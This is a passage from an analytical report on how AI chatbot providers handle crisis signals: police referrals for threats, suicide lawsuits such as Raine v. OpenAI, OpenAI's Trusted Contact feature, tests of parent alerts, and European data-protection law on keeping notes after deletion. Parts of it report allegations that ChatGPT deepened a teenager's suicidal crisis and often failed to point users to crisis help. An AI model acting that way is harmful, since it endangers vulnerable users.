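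The finding that OpenAI limits referral to serious or imminent harm depends on which of two conflicting documents takes priority. Its April notice describes referral for planned violence, while its US privacy policy lets it share data with governments for much broader reasons, such as protecting its own property. The researchers gave priority to the notice because it deals specifically with referral. They had first given priority to the privacy policy, and under that reading no company limits referral to serious or imminent harm. OpenAI could remove the doubt with one sentence saying which document governs.

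Under either reading, no company discloses which facts lead to a referral. "Imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk, but a user cannot tell from it whether buying a gun, naming a school or writing the same angry sentence every night would be enough for a referral. A company might object that a published list would teach attackers what to leave out, but Cheon and colleagues ask for the deciding factors, not the detection algorithm, and factors such as a target, a weapon and a date are hardly secret. The study covers only what companies publish, so company reviewers may well work from a detailed internal list.

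### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's system flagged the conversation, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and court records show a felony charge dated 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She denied intending an attack, according to the Polish news site RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*.

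Anthropic told the police within days, whereas OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 without telling them. The threat and the message about the gun were more alarming together than either was alone, and a record kept for a few days was enough to connect them. Because Anthropic acted this quickly, it did not need to keep records for years.

Nobody can say whether the referral prevented a shooting, because outsiders can't tell whether she was dangerous or venting. The arrest may have saved lives, but she may instead be facing a felony charge for venting, in words that she says she wrote to a diary.

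The Florida statute behind the charge covers a threat made in a way that lets another person view it, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. A chat with Claude might qualify because Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations, whereas a paper diary in a drawer probably would not. If a court accepts that reasoning, the human review that is supposed to protect users from a classifier's mistakes would also help turn a private outburst into a crime. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval for any use of a referred chat to punish someone for the chat itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way.

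The standard Anthropic applied is also unclear. Its privacy policy permits disclosure to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its policy on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, but it may cover only replies to the police.

Tom's Hardware describes other recent cases that ended very differently. In August a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest him. In March OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI because he had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

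These cases reached the news because of an arrest, a famous target or a conviction, so they are a poor guide to the typical referral. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but it excludes referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Companies could publish how many users they refer, how many of those the police contact and how many they charge. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate how many harmless people companies refer under a given threshold.

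### The threat in case D

In case D, a man writes on Monday that he is going to kill a colleague, whom he names. The harm is serious and the target is identifiable, but he has mentioned no weapon or date. Under the criteria of Cheon and colleagues, a reviewer would first read the surrounding conversation. If the threat followed an hour of complaints about work and nothing suggested preparation, the provider would not call the police. It could respond in the chat, point him to support and restrict what the chatbot helps him with.

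On Thursday he asks when the colleague usually leaves the building. Together with Monday's message, this suggests that he is preparing to act and perhaps has a time in mind, though on its own the question could be about giving someone a lift. A reviewer who saw both messages would have good reason to refer the case to the police. The police would need the threat, the question and whatever identifies him and his colleague, but not what he wrote on Tuesday about his divorce.

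A provider that waits for this second message before referring someone to the police has to keep the first. If it acts on Monday's evidence alone, it can delete sooner but will report many more people who were only angry. OpenAI's new threshold moves towards early referral, which ought to reduce its need to keep old threats, but the company has not shortened any retention period for that reason. Wrongly keeping a man's threat for a few weeks under strict access rules seems much easier to correct than wrongly sending armed officers to his door.

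Banning him on Monday could make things worse. If he had kept his account, a safety summary might have connected the two messages. If he opens a new account and the provider does not recognise him, ChatGPT will have no history when he asks Thursday's question and may simply help. A provider that closes an account over a threat should therefore either keep enough information to recognise the user or leave the account open with limits, so that the system can still connect his next question to the threat.

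## Suicide lawsuits, Trusted Contact and consent given in advance

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that he denied to his therapist, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices, and in August 2025 they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. The case is about what a company owes a person whose crisis is already in its records, rather than about a request to forget. The answer will affect whether companies want to hold such records.

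### What OpenAI allegedly had on record

OpenAI's moderation software scores how likely messages and images are to involve self-harm, violence and other categories. According to Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's saved memory also included his age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline".

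The family's lawyers present these scores as OpenAI's own records. But they attribute one score to the Moderation API, which OpenAI offers to outside developers, so the lawyers may have calculated the scores themselves from the chats on Adam's devices. A score that OpenAI stored in March 2025 would help to show what the company knew, while one that a lawyer calculated after Adam's death would show only what it could have found out.

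The last image that Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, though anyone who had read the earlier chats would have found it alarming. This is the lawsuit's best argument for using old signals to interpret new ones. But the Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT had months of evidence and OpenAI had programmed it to assume innocent intent at each new request. Keeping signals longer does not help if the model does not use the history it already has.

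On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The company was also researching how ChatGPT could respond properly when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another. Its safety summaries now address this problem.

### The claims and the defence

The Raines make seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and the other that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. The family does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless to win these. Two negligence claims cover the same faults, but for these the family must prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the parents'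 own loss, and a "survival" claim that Adam could have brought himself if he had lived.

According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), strict liability traditionally covers products but not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let the design and warning claims proceed. National Law Review interprets the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. The case settled before the court ruled on the merits.

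OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

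OpenAI based much of this defence on what Adam had typed. It filed the chat logs under seal, but its lawyers could still use them against his parents' claims. A person who tells a chatbot that her family ignored her may be creating evidence for the company in a later lawsuit. The figure of 100 referrals is also awkward for OpenAI, because it suggests that its software repeatedly detected signs that something was wrong.

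In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought 12 suits, including *Raine*, together for joint handling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that in four of them the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against aiding suicide. By 1 December there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They were still pending, and the two sides disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product.

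### A confidant without a therapist's duties

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a health policy analyst in Washington. In the months before her death by suicide in February 2025, she confided in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how bad things were. The friend later found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

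ChatGPT recommended the 988 helpline, though nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Her daughter might also have told nobody even without the chatbot, and one case is not enough to show which is right. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue.

Rottenberg's therapist owed her a duty of care but lacked the information that OpenAI had. OpenAI denies having a therapist's duties. The California Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who was 24, received counselling from pastors at his church. In March 1979 he survived a suicide attempt and told two of the pastors in hospital that he was sorry it had failed. They did not tell his doctors or his family, and he died about three weeks later.

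His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such legal duty. It distinguished *Bellah v. Greenson*, in which a psychiatrist was treating the patient, and held that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. The majority also feared that liability would discourage people from offering this kind of counselling. Two justices would have recognised a limited duty to advise him to see a doctor, but thought the pastors had done that.

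*Nally* helps OpenAI against the claim that it learned of a user's crisis and told nobody. It helps much less against the claim that ChatGPT made the crisis worse, which is central to the Raines' case. The court was also protecting volunteers and clergy who counsel people they know, and that concern applies less to a company that sells subscriptions to millions of strangers.

### Does a kept signal make a company easier to sue?

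Plaintiffs' lawyers already use crisis signals as proof that a provider knew of a danger. In a suit described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that a reviewer restored it the next day, although the chats named people he was stalking. She later reported him to OpenAI. Police arrested him in January 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge families also base part of their negligence claim on a flagged account.

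OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can make that argument more easily when its files contain no flag or reviewer's note, so a cautious company lawyer might well prefer a system that detects less and deletes sooner.

But deleting signals protects a company less than this lawyer might hope. Under *Nally*, knowledge alone does not create a duty, so keeping a note should not create one either. Strict liability depends on how dangerous the product is, not on what the company knew about one user. OpenAI also cannot plausibly deny knowing that suicidal people use ChatGPT, since it has said that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR converts that to more than 1.35 million people. Erasing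 the company's copy may not remove the evidence either, since Raine's parents and Rottenberg's friend both found the chats on the user's own device. And a company with no record could not show that its chatbot had told someone to seek help 100 times.

The incentive not to review chats is strongest under a legal theory called negligent undertaking. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim. Under the theory, someone who takes on a task to protect another person must do it with reasonable care, even if he had no duty to start. Courts usually limit this to cases where the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the protection. A company that reviews chats badly may therefore be liable under a theory that wouldn't apply if it had never reviewed them.

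Legislators could remove much of that incentive by requiring every large provider to take reasonable steps to detect signs of a crisis, instead of letting the duty depend on what is in a company's files. Some states have begun to do something similar by requiring crisis protocols for companion chatbots. Legislators could also specify that keeping a short safety note does not by itself oblige a company to contact anyone, because without such a rule the company's lawyers have more reason to want useful notes deleted.

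### Self-harm and the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", because people's interactions with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

Privacy alone does not explain why OpenAI treats threats to others differently, because a man who threatens a colleague may consider his chat just as private. The reasoning in *Bellah* is a better defence of the policy. The number of reports also matters, because OpenAI would send the police well over a million a week if it reported everyone with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

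The policy appears to hold for adults, though OpenAI left room to change it by using the word "currently". The OpenAI documents that Cheon and colleagues examined in October 2026 still separated self-harm from threats to others. Minors are an exception. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

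The lawsuits press OpenAI to report more. The Raines argue that any reasonable system would have alerted the authorities. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who lived in Lebanon, sued in October 2026 because nobody alerted them or the authorities after he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. He died 23 days after asking. OpenAI keeps even temporary chats for up to 30 days, so a lack of stored data probably did not prevent a warning. The company would have needed a person to contact and a rule that allowed it to contact them.

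### Trusted Contact, step by step

For adults, OpenAI now has such a rule if the user has agreed to it beforehand. It began offering Trusted Contact in May 2026, and Business Standard describes how it works:

1. A user aged at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask somebody else.
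3. OpenAI's automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may hear about it. It encourages her to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
5. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
6. If they confirm a serious concern, the contact gets an email, text message or app notification. It mentions a worrying discussion of self-harm and links to expert guidance, but includes no transcript.
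7. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Signing up for Trusted Contact is a form of advance consent, meaning permission given while well for others to act, or to keep information, in a later crisis. It covers having staff read a chat and telling someone outside the company, two of the most intrusive things a provider can do. The user also knows who will be told, unlike someone who confides in a helpline and is surprised when an ambulance arrives.

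Trusted Contact needs very little retention. Suppose the woman in case B had named her sister. She writes at eleven on Monday night, a reviewer confirms the concern by midnight, and the sister gets a message. If the woman tells her sister on Thursday that she is giving up the cat, her sister already has a reason to worry and can ask about it. For this purpose, OpenAI could erase Monday's chat on Tuesday. A safety summary would matter more if the woman had no one to name, or never told her sister about the cat.

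The feature's good qualities also limit it. People who hide a crisis from everyone may be the least willing to name a contact, and Rottenberg did not tell her family or a close friend about hers. The notice in step 4 respects the user, but it also gives her time to remove her sister before the reviewer finishes. Since she may remove a contact at any time, OpenAI should presumably then stop the alert. A contact may also feel reassured by silence and stop checking on the user, and that kind of reliance could support a negligent undertaking claim.

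Meeting the one-hour aim also depends on how many people sign up. If one in a hundred of the 1.35 million weekly users NPR reported had an active contact, reviewers would face about 13,500 cases a week, or 80 an hour around the clock. A large company could manage that, but reviewers who hurry will miss some emergencies and frighten some families needlessly.

### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact extended an alert system that OpenAI had built for parents of teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive a notification in some high-risk situations. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about technology, tested these alerts for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated 7 October 2026).

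The testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. After checking that the new mode was active, they ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where it should have.

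A dozen accounts is a small sample, but still informative. If the system alerted parents in one case out of five, 13 independent attempts would produce no alert only about 5% of the time. The true rate for a new account is therefore probably lower than one in five, and it is certainly hard to believe that most explicit disclosures lead to an alert.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than the severity of a single message. That is plausible, but older accounts may differ in other ways. OpenAI might wait before it trusts a newly linked account, or reviewers might recognise a tester's script. To check, testers could build up weeks of history on several accounts, delete it on half of them and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

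That experiment would be relevant to deletion. If alerts depend on history and deletion removes it, a teenager who clears her chats every evening might never trigger one. If alerts still arrive, OpenAI must be keeping some crisis signal that the teenager thinks she has erased. Neither result would justify keeping everything. A parent who has just linked an account reasonably expects an explicit statement of suicidal intent to trigger an alert, and acting on one message requires no history. The institute receives some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it assesses, but says it has full editorial independence.

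### A deletion request in the middle of a crisis

An adult who wants to delete her own words does not normally owe anyone a reason. Courts and doctors presume that adults can decide for themselves. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, for example, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. Many people with suicidal thoughts understand what deleting a chat does. The woman in case B may want the chat deleted because she is ashamed, because her partner might read her phone, or because she wrote Monday's message in the worst hour of a bad day.

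But she might want something different by Friday. A suicidal crisis can narrow a person's attention so much that they barely think about the coming week, and the intention to die often passes. The crisis may be why she deletes the chat, just as it could be why she refuses to answer the door.

John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good, but he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice may not express what the person really wants, whereas hard paternalism overrides a choice that does. Soft paternalism can justify a short delay in erasing a note about a user's crisis, since the provider can erase it later but cannot restore it, though the company's belief that the user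 would be safer cannot justify keeping the note for a year on the same grounds.

Critics can fairly object that if a company treats a deletion request as a symptom of the crisis, the user has no way to make a valid one. The company can take a calm request as a sign that she is concealing a plan and an angry one as a sign of distress. A user who regrets describing an affair, by contrast, gets his chat deleted without anyone questioning his judgement. People who mention suicide would learn that the company takes their instructions less seriously than other people's, and some would stop mentioning it.

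The objection is decisive against any system that tries to judge from the chat whether the user is competent, because a classifier cannot assess capacity and a reviewer who has never met her cannot do so reliably. The objection is weaker against a fixed delay of a few days that the provider announces in advance and applies without judging her state of mind. Even so, such a delay burdens only people in crisis, so it should apply to as little information as possible.

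The provider can also carry out most of her request immediately. It can remove the chat from her screen, stop using it for personalisation and start erasing the transcript, keeping only a sentence or two. This protects her if her partner picks up the phone on Tuesday. When ChatGPT follows up on Thursday, it should ask how she is without mentioning Monday, in case he is reading.

The argument for delay does not apply in case C, because the woman is well. If the provider still delays erasing the old message, it is no longer doing so to check what she wants.

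### Choosing while well

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well sets out the treatment she would accept or refuse in a later crisis, and often names someone to decide for her. If she also asks others to follow the directive even if she objects during the crisis, it becomes a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas to be released.

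In a 2006 survey of about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities, Swanson and colleagues found that between 4% and 13% had completed a psychiatric advance directive, depending on the city, while at least two-thirds wanted to if they had help. In a trial the group published the same year, 61% of patients who met a trained facilitator completed a directive or appointed someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of those who received written information and a referral. A chatbot company that hid the option to consent in advance in a settings menu could expect the share of users who choose it to be closer to 3%.

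Patients disagree about whether they should be able to revoke a directive during a crisis. Srebnik and colleagues (2005) helped 106 outpatients write directives, and 57% wanted theirs to be irrevocable while they lacked capacity. In a British survey of people with bipolar disorder (Gergel and colleagues, 2021), 82% of 565 respondents supported directives that bind the person who writes them. Most supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents had volunteered for the survey, and the question was about treatment rather than data. Still, the figures suggest that many patients, and not only doctors, want binding directives. But a large minority of Srebnik's patients did not choose one, which counts against imposing them on everyone.

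Washington State lets a patient specify in her advance directive whether she may revoke it while incapacitated. If she does not choose that option, she cannot revoke it until she regains capacity. A chatbot provider could offer a similar choice about crisis signals. The user would decide whether the provider could keep a short note after a deletion, for how long, and how quickly she could change her mind. The provider would ask at a quiet moment rather than right after a disclosure, and ask again a week later before a binding choice took effect.

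An advance directive usually takes effect when a professional finds that the patient lacks capacity. A chatbot provider cannot copy that trigger and would have to rely on a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. The user's consent should therefore cover only a small intervention, such as a note that lets ChatGPT ask how she is. Alerting a relative would need separate permission, and the consent would not authorise a call to the police.

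The table applies three possible choices, with a 14-day note as an example.

| Choice made while well | Case B: she deletes everything on Monday night | Case C: she deletes everything months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deletion removes the note too | ChatGPT has no note on Thursday and simply helps with the advertisement | Nothing remains |
| The note lasts 14 days, but she can cancel it at once | ChatGPT asks how she is, unless she has also cancelled the note | The note has already expired |
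| The note lasts 14 days, and cancelling takes 72 hours | ChatGPT asks how she is on Thursday afternoon, even if she cancelled on Monday night | The note has already expired |

Under the third choice, if she cancels at 11:30 on Monday night, the note is deleted at the same time on Thursday. She has bound herself for three days, which is long enough to cover the request about the cat, and she can still refuse to answer when ChatGPT asks. The wait has to be shorter than the time the note would otherwise be kept, or cancelling would achieve nothing.

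The provider should respect the first choice as much as the third. If she decided while well that deletion should always mean deletion, the provider cannot claim on Monday night to be protecting her settled wishes. Some people who choose this will later come to harm that a note might have prevented. The provider can explain that risk when it asks her, but if it keeps the note after she chooses deletion, it was not being honest when it offered her the choice.

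A person may also judge badly while well. She may underestimate how exposed a note would make her feel, or agree because the company made the "yes" button larger. People who have been through a crisis are better placed to choose, and a yearly reminder would let them reconsider. If someone has never answered the question, the provider has to guess what she would want. That uncertainty can support a pause of a few days on Monday night, but in case C she has told the provider what she wants by deleting the chat.

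## European data protection law and the vital-interests exception

In Europe, a provider needs a legal ground to keep even one sentence about a user's crisis after the user deletes the chat. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, requires every organisation that decides why and how to use personal data to have a legal ground for each use, and storage counts as a use. Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU and has amended it since.

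Suppose the woman lives in Dublin. A lawyer would first work out what she has asked for, then look in Article 6 of the GDPR for a legal basis for keeping the note. Because her message concerns her health, the provider also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. If it lacks either, keeping the note is unlawful and she can have it erased.

### What her click means in law

The GDPR does not require specific wording to exercise a right, so pressing a button can be enough. The button's meaning depends on what the provider offered and which legal basis it relied on.

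| What she does | Closest legal equivalent | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes a chat | Request for erasure (Article 17) | The provider must erase it without undue delay, if one of the listed grounds applies |
| Switches memory off | Withdrawal of consent if personalisation rested on consent, otherwise an objection (Article 21) | Personalisation stops, but the old chats may stay |
| Opens a temporary chat | No request, since there is nothing to erase yet | Her choice affects what she can reasonably expect |
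| Archives a chat | A product setting | No legal effect |
| Types "please forget that" | Arguably a request for erasure | The provider should find out what she wants gone |

She has a right to erasure only if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies. The most relevant are that the provider no longer needs the data for its purpose, that she has withdrawn her consent and no other legal basis exists, that she has successfully objected, or that keeping the data was unlawful. Once she has deleted Monday's chat, the provider doesn't need the transcript to give her the service. To keep the note, it would have to argue that it still needs it for a separate purpose, her safety.

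A company normally has a month to respond to a request, and OpenAI's 30 days fit within that. But the month is an outer limit for responding and doesn't entitle the company to keep using the data. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the GDPR's official text, a company may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because it is repetitive, but must prove that it is. A single deletion request made after a crisis is not unfounded or excessive.

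If a user objects under Article 21, the provider must stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. She is supposed to object for reasons that relate to her own situation. A delete button has no room for reasons, but a provider that designed the button is in a weak position to complain that she gave none. More importantly, she can object if the provider relies on its legitimate interests but not if it relies on vital interests, which gives the provider a reason to choose vital interests.

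### Vital interests or legitimate interests

The vital-interests basis is in Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR. Courts use the GDPR's preamble, known as its recitals, to interpret the regulation. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 46 UK GDPR*, this basis is a last resort only when an organisation uses one person's data to protect another, though lawyers often call it a last resort without that qualification. The provider could therefore rely on it to protect the woman's own life in case B, even if another basis were available.

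The provider would still have to show that the note is necessary. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Vital interests* that this basis fails if the organisation can reasonably protect the person in a less intrusive way. On Monday night, the chatbot can give a caring reply without a stored note. For Thursday, the provider can argue that the danger probably continues and that the request about the cat would look worrying only with some trace of Monday's conversation. The provider can no longer make that argument by the time she deletes the chat in case C.

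The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has also limited who can use this basis. Its July 2023 judgment came from a German competition case against Meta, which had collected data about Facebook users from other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. The court held that a commercial social network cannot rely on protecting users' lives to justify such processing "absolutely and in a purely abstract and preventive manner". The court was not asked about suicide prevention. Its ruling concerned that bulk collection and left the national court to verify the facts, as the operative part in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) shows.

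A note that a particular user has said she will kill herself is hardly abstract. But the classifier that flagged her scans every user's messages in case one of them is in danger, which is close to what the court ruled out. Vital interests might therefore support the note but not the scanning that produced it. The ICO likewise considers this basis less suitable for large-scale processing.

For the scanning, and perhaps for the note too, the provider would rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). These must be interests of the provider or a third party, and the woman's survival is, strictly speaking, an interest of neither. The provider would therefore have to cite its own interest in running a product that doesn't endanger its users. That should be acceptable, since the CJEU was willing to accept network security as a legitimate interest and did not rule out product improvement.

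The court attached conditions, though. The company must have told users which interest it is pursuing, must process only what is strictly necessary, and must not override users' more important interests. A two-sentence note meets the second condition much more easily than a transcript does. On the third condition, the judges gave weight to what users could reasonably expect. Someone who has just chosen "Unpersonalized" does not expect the chatbot to use her words in another chat. A sentence in a help article probably won't change that expectation, but a line on the screen where she makes the choice might.

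If she then deletes the chat and the provider treats this as an objection, it must show compelling grounds for keeping the data. Its grounds are about as compelling as they can be in case B, where she stated her intent three days earlier. They are weaker in case C, because the statement is old and she is now well.

### The extra rule for health data

Article 9 prohibits the use of several kinds of sensitive data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. This prohibition almost certainly covers a statement of suicidal intent. It probably also covers a classifier score, because the score is meant to reveal the user's state of mind.

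*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* also contains a vital-interests exception, but it is narrower and applies only where the person the data concern is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". The standard example is an unconscious patient arriving at an emergency department. The ICO concludes that an organisation cannot use the exception for someone who can consent, even if they refuse. A German legal commentary, Thomas Helbing's *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, reaches the same conclusion for a person who can decide, even where the processing seems sensible to the company.

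The requirement that the person be incapable of consenting is the main obstacle to keeping a crisis signal against the user's wishes. The woman in case B found the right menu, chose the chat, confirmed the deletion and then remembered to delete the saved memory. To use the exception, the company would have to claim that someone who had just given it a clear instruction was incapable of consenting.

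British law used to have a broader exception. The Data Protection Act 1998 let an organisation rely on vital interests when it could not reasonably be expected to obtain consent, or when it needed to protect another person and someone had unreasonably withheld consent. The GDPR's exception includes neither provision.

The provider's best reply is that pressing "delete" proves very little about a user's capacity to make that decision. The test for capacity varies by country. In England, a person must be able to understand, remember and weigh up the relevant information, and communicate a choice. Someone with severe depression or psychosis may know what "delete" does and still be unable to weigh how she might feel in a few days.

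That is true of some people in a suicidal crisis, but the provider cannot tell from a chat which ones. A general theory that suicidal people cannot decide for themselves would contradict the presumption that adults have capacity. It would also invalidate their agreement to Trusted Contact if they gave it while suicidal. Capacity also depends on the decision being made. Whether a company may keep two sentences for a fortnight is a fairly simple question, so the provider can ask her, and if she can answer, the exception no longer applies.

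Even where the incapacity argument succeeds, it applies only while the person lacks capacity. Someone who lacked capacity on Monday night may well have regained it by Wednesday, and from then on the provider would need her consent or another exception. The argument could justify keeping the data for a few days in an extreme case, but never for a standard retention period.

The exception works best when a user can no longer respond. If she writes that she has already harmed herself and her messages become confused and then stop, the provider can treat her as physically incapable of giving consent and give an ambulance service the information it needs. Samaritans makes a similar exception for its callers. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, writes in *Vital interest and data protection* that administrative hurdles should never delay processing that protects a life. None of this requires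 the provider to keep a note once the emergency is over.

### When the danger is to somebody else

A threat to kill a colleague is not in itself health data, so Article 9 may not apply to Monday's message in case D. It does apply if the provider also keeps what the man wrote about his depression, or labels him unstable. The vital-interests exception covers protecting other people's lives, but only if the man whose data is kept is incapable of consenting. If he is lucid, the exception fails, even though his colleague is the one in danger. The practical solution is to keep the threat and leave out his diagnosis.

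Article 10 of the GDPR may also restrict keeping records of a user's threat to kill someone. Such threats are a crime in many countries, and private companies may process data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it. Lawyers disagree about whether a suspicion that no court has examined counts as data about an offence.

In this situation, Recital 46 does make vital interests a last resort as the basis under Article 6. The ICO suggests considering legitimate interests first, because that basis requires the organisation to balance the two people's interests. Legitimate interests works reasonably well as a basis for storing a threat so that the chatbot can refuse on Thursday to say when the colleague leaves work, because the provider has its own interest in not helping with a murder.

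It is harder to find a legal basis for telling the police. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that a private company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement to prevent or prosecute crimes, because this has nothing to do with its commercial activity. It can share the data if the law obliges it to. If no law does, the provider has a good argument for relying on vital interests when the threat is specific and serious, since no other basis is obviously available.

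Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act may be such a law. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a private conversation with a language model counts as hosting. If it does, a provider in the EU would have a duty to report case D that the American law on stored communications does not impose. The duty would not cover cases A, B and C, because suicide is not a crime. Article 18 also does not require companies to store messages in case a crime comes to light later. The CJEU, too, warned against inferring a duty to store data when it asked the German court to check whether Meta was really under any obligation to collect and keep data preventively.

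### Consent, public interest and the limits of erasure

Explicit consent is the simplest exception in Article 9, and it suits a choice the user makes while well. But the CJEU held that users must be free to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the service, so a provider could not make the note a condition of using the chatbot. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. A note that the user can cancel at once meets this requirement, but one that takes 72 hours to cancel probably doesn't, because if the user withdraws consent on Monday and ChatGPT reads the note on Thursday, the provider needs another legal basis for that use. European law therefore leaves less room for a Ulysses contract about data than some mental health laws leave for one about treatment.

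A provider might ask for consent and fall back on another legal basis when the user says no. *Changing the lawful basis for processing personal data to help vulnerable customers*, by the British law firm Foot Anstey, covers a similar case, in which companies were considering whether to put vulnerable customers on a register for extra help without asking them. The firm warns that some customers may have withheld consent on purpose and could complain to the ICO. A user who declined to have a note kept, and later found that the provider had kept one anyway, would have a strong complaint of the same kind.

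Another exception covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Preventing suicide surely qualifies, but a company cannot invoke the exception on that ground alone, because it also requires an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim and protects the people concerned. In the Meta case, the CJEU thought it unlikely that a commercial network had been given any public task of promoting safety. A parliament could fill this gap with a statute that lets chatbot providers keep a short note for, say, a week after a deletion, restricts who can see it and bans every other use. For case B, such a statute would be a far more secure legal basis than an argument about capacity. Clinicians have a separate exception, but it requires a professional bound by secrecy, which a chatbot is not.

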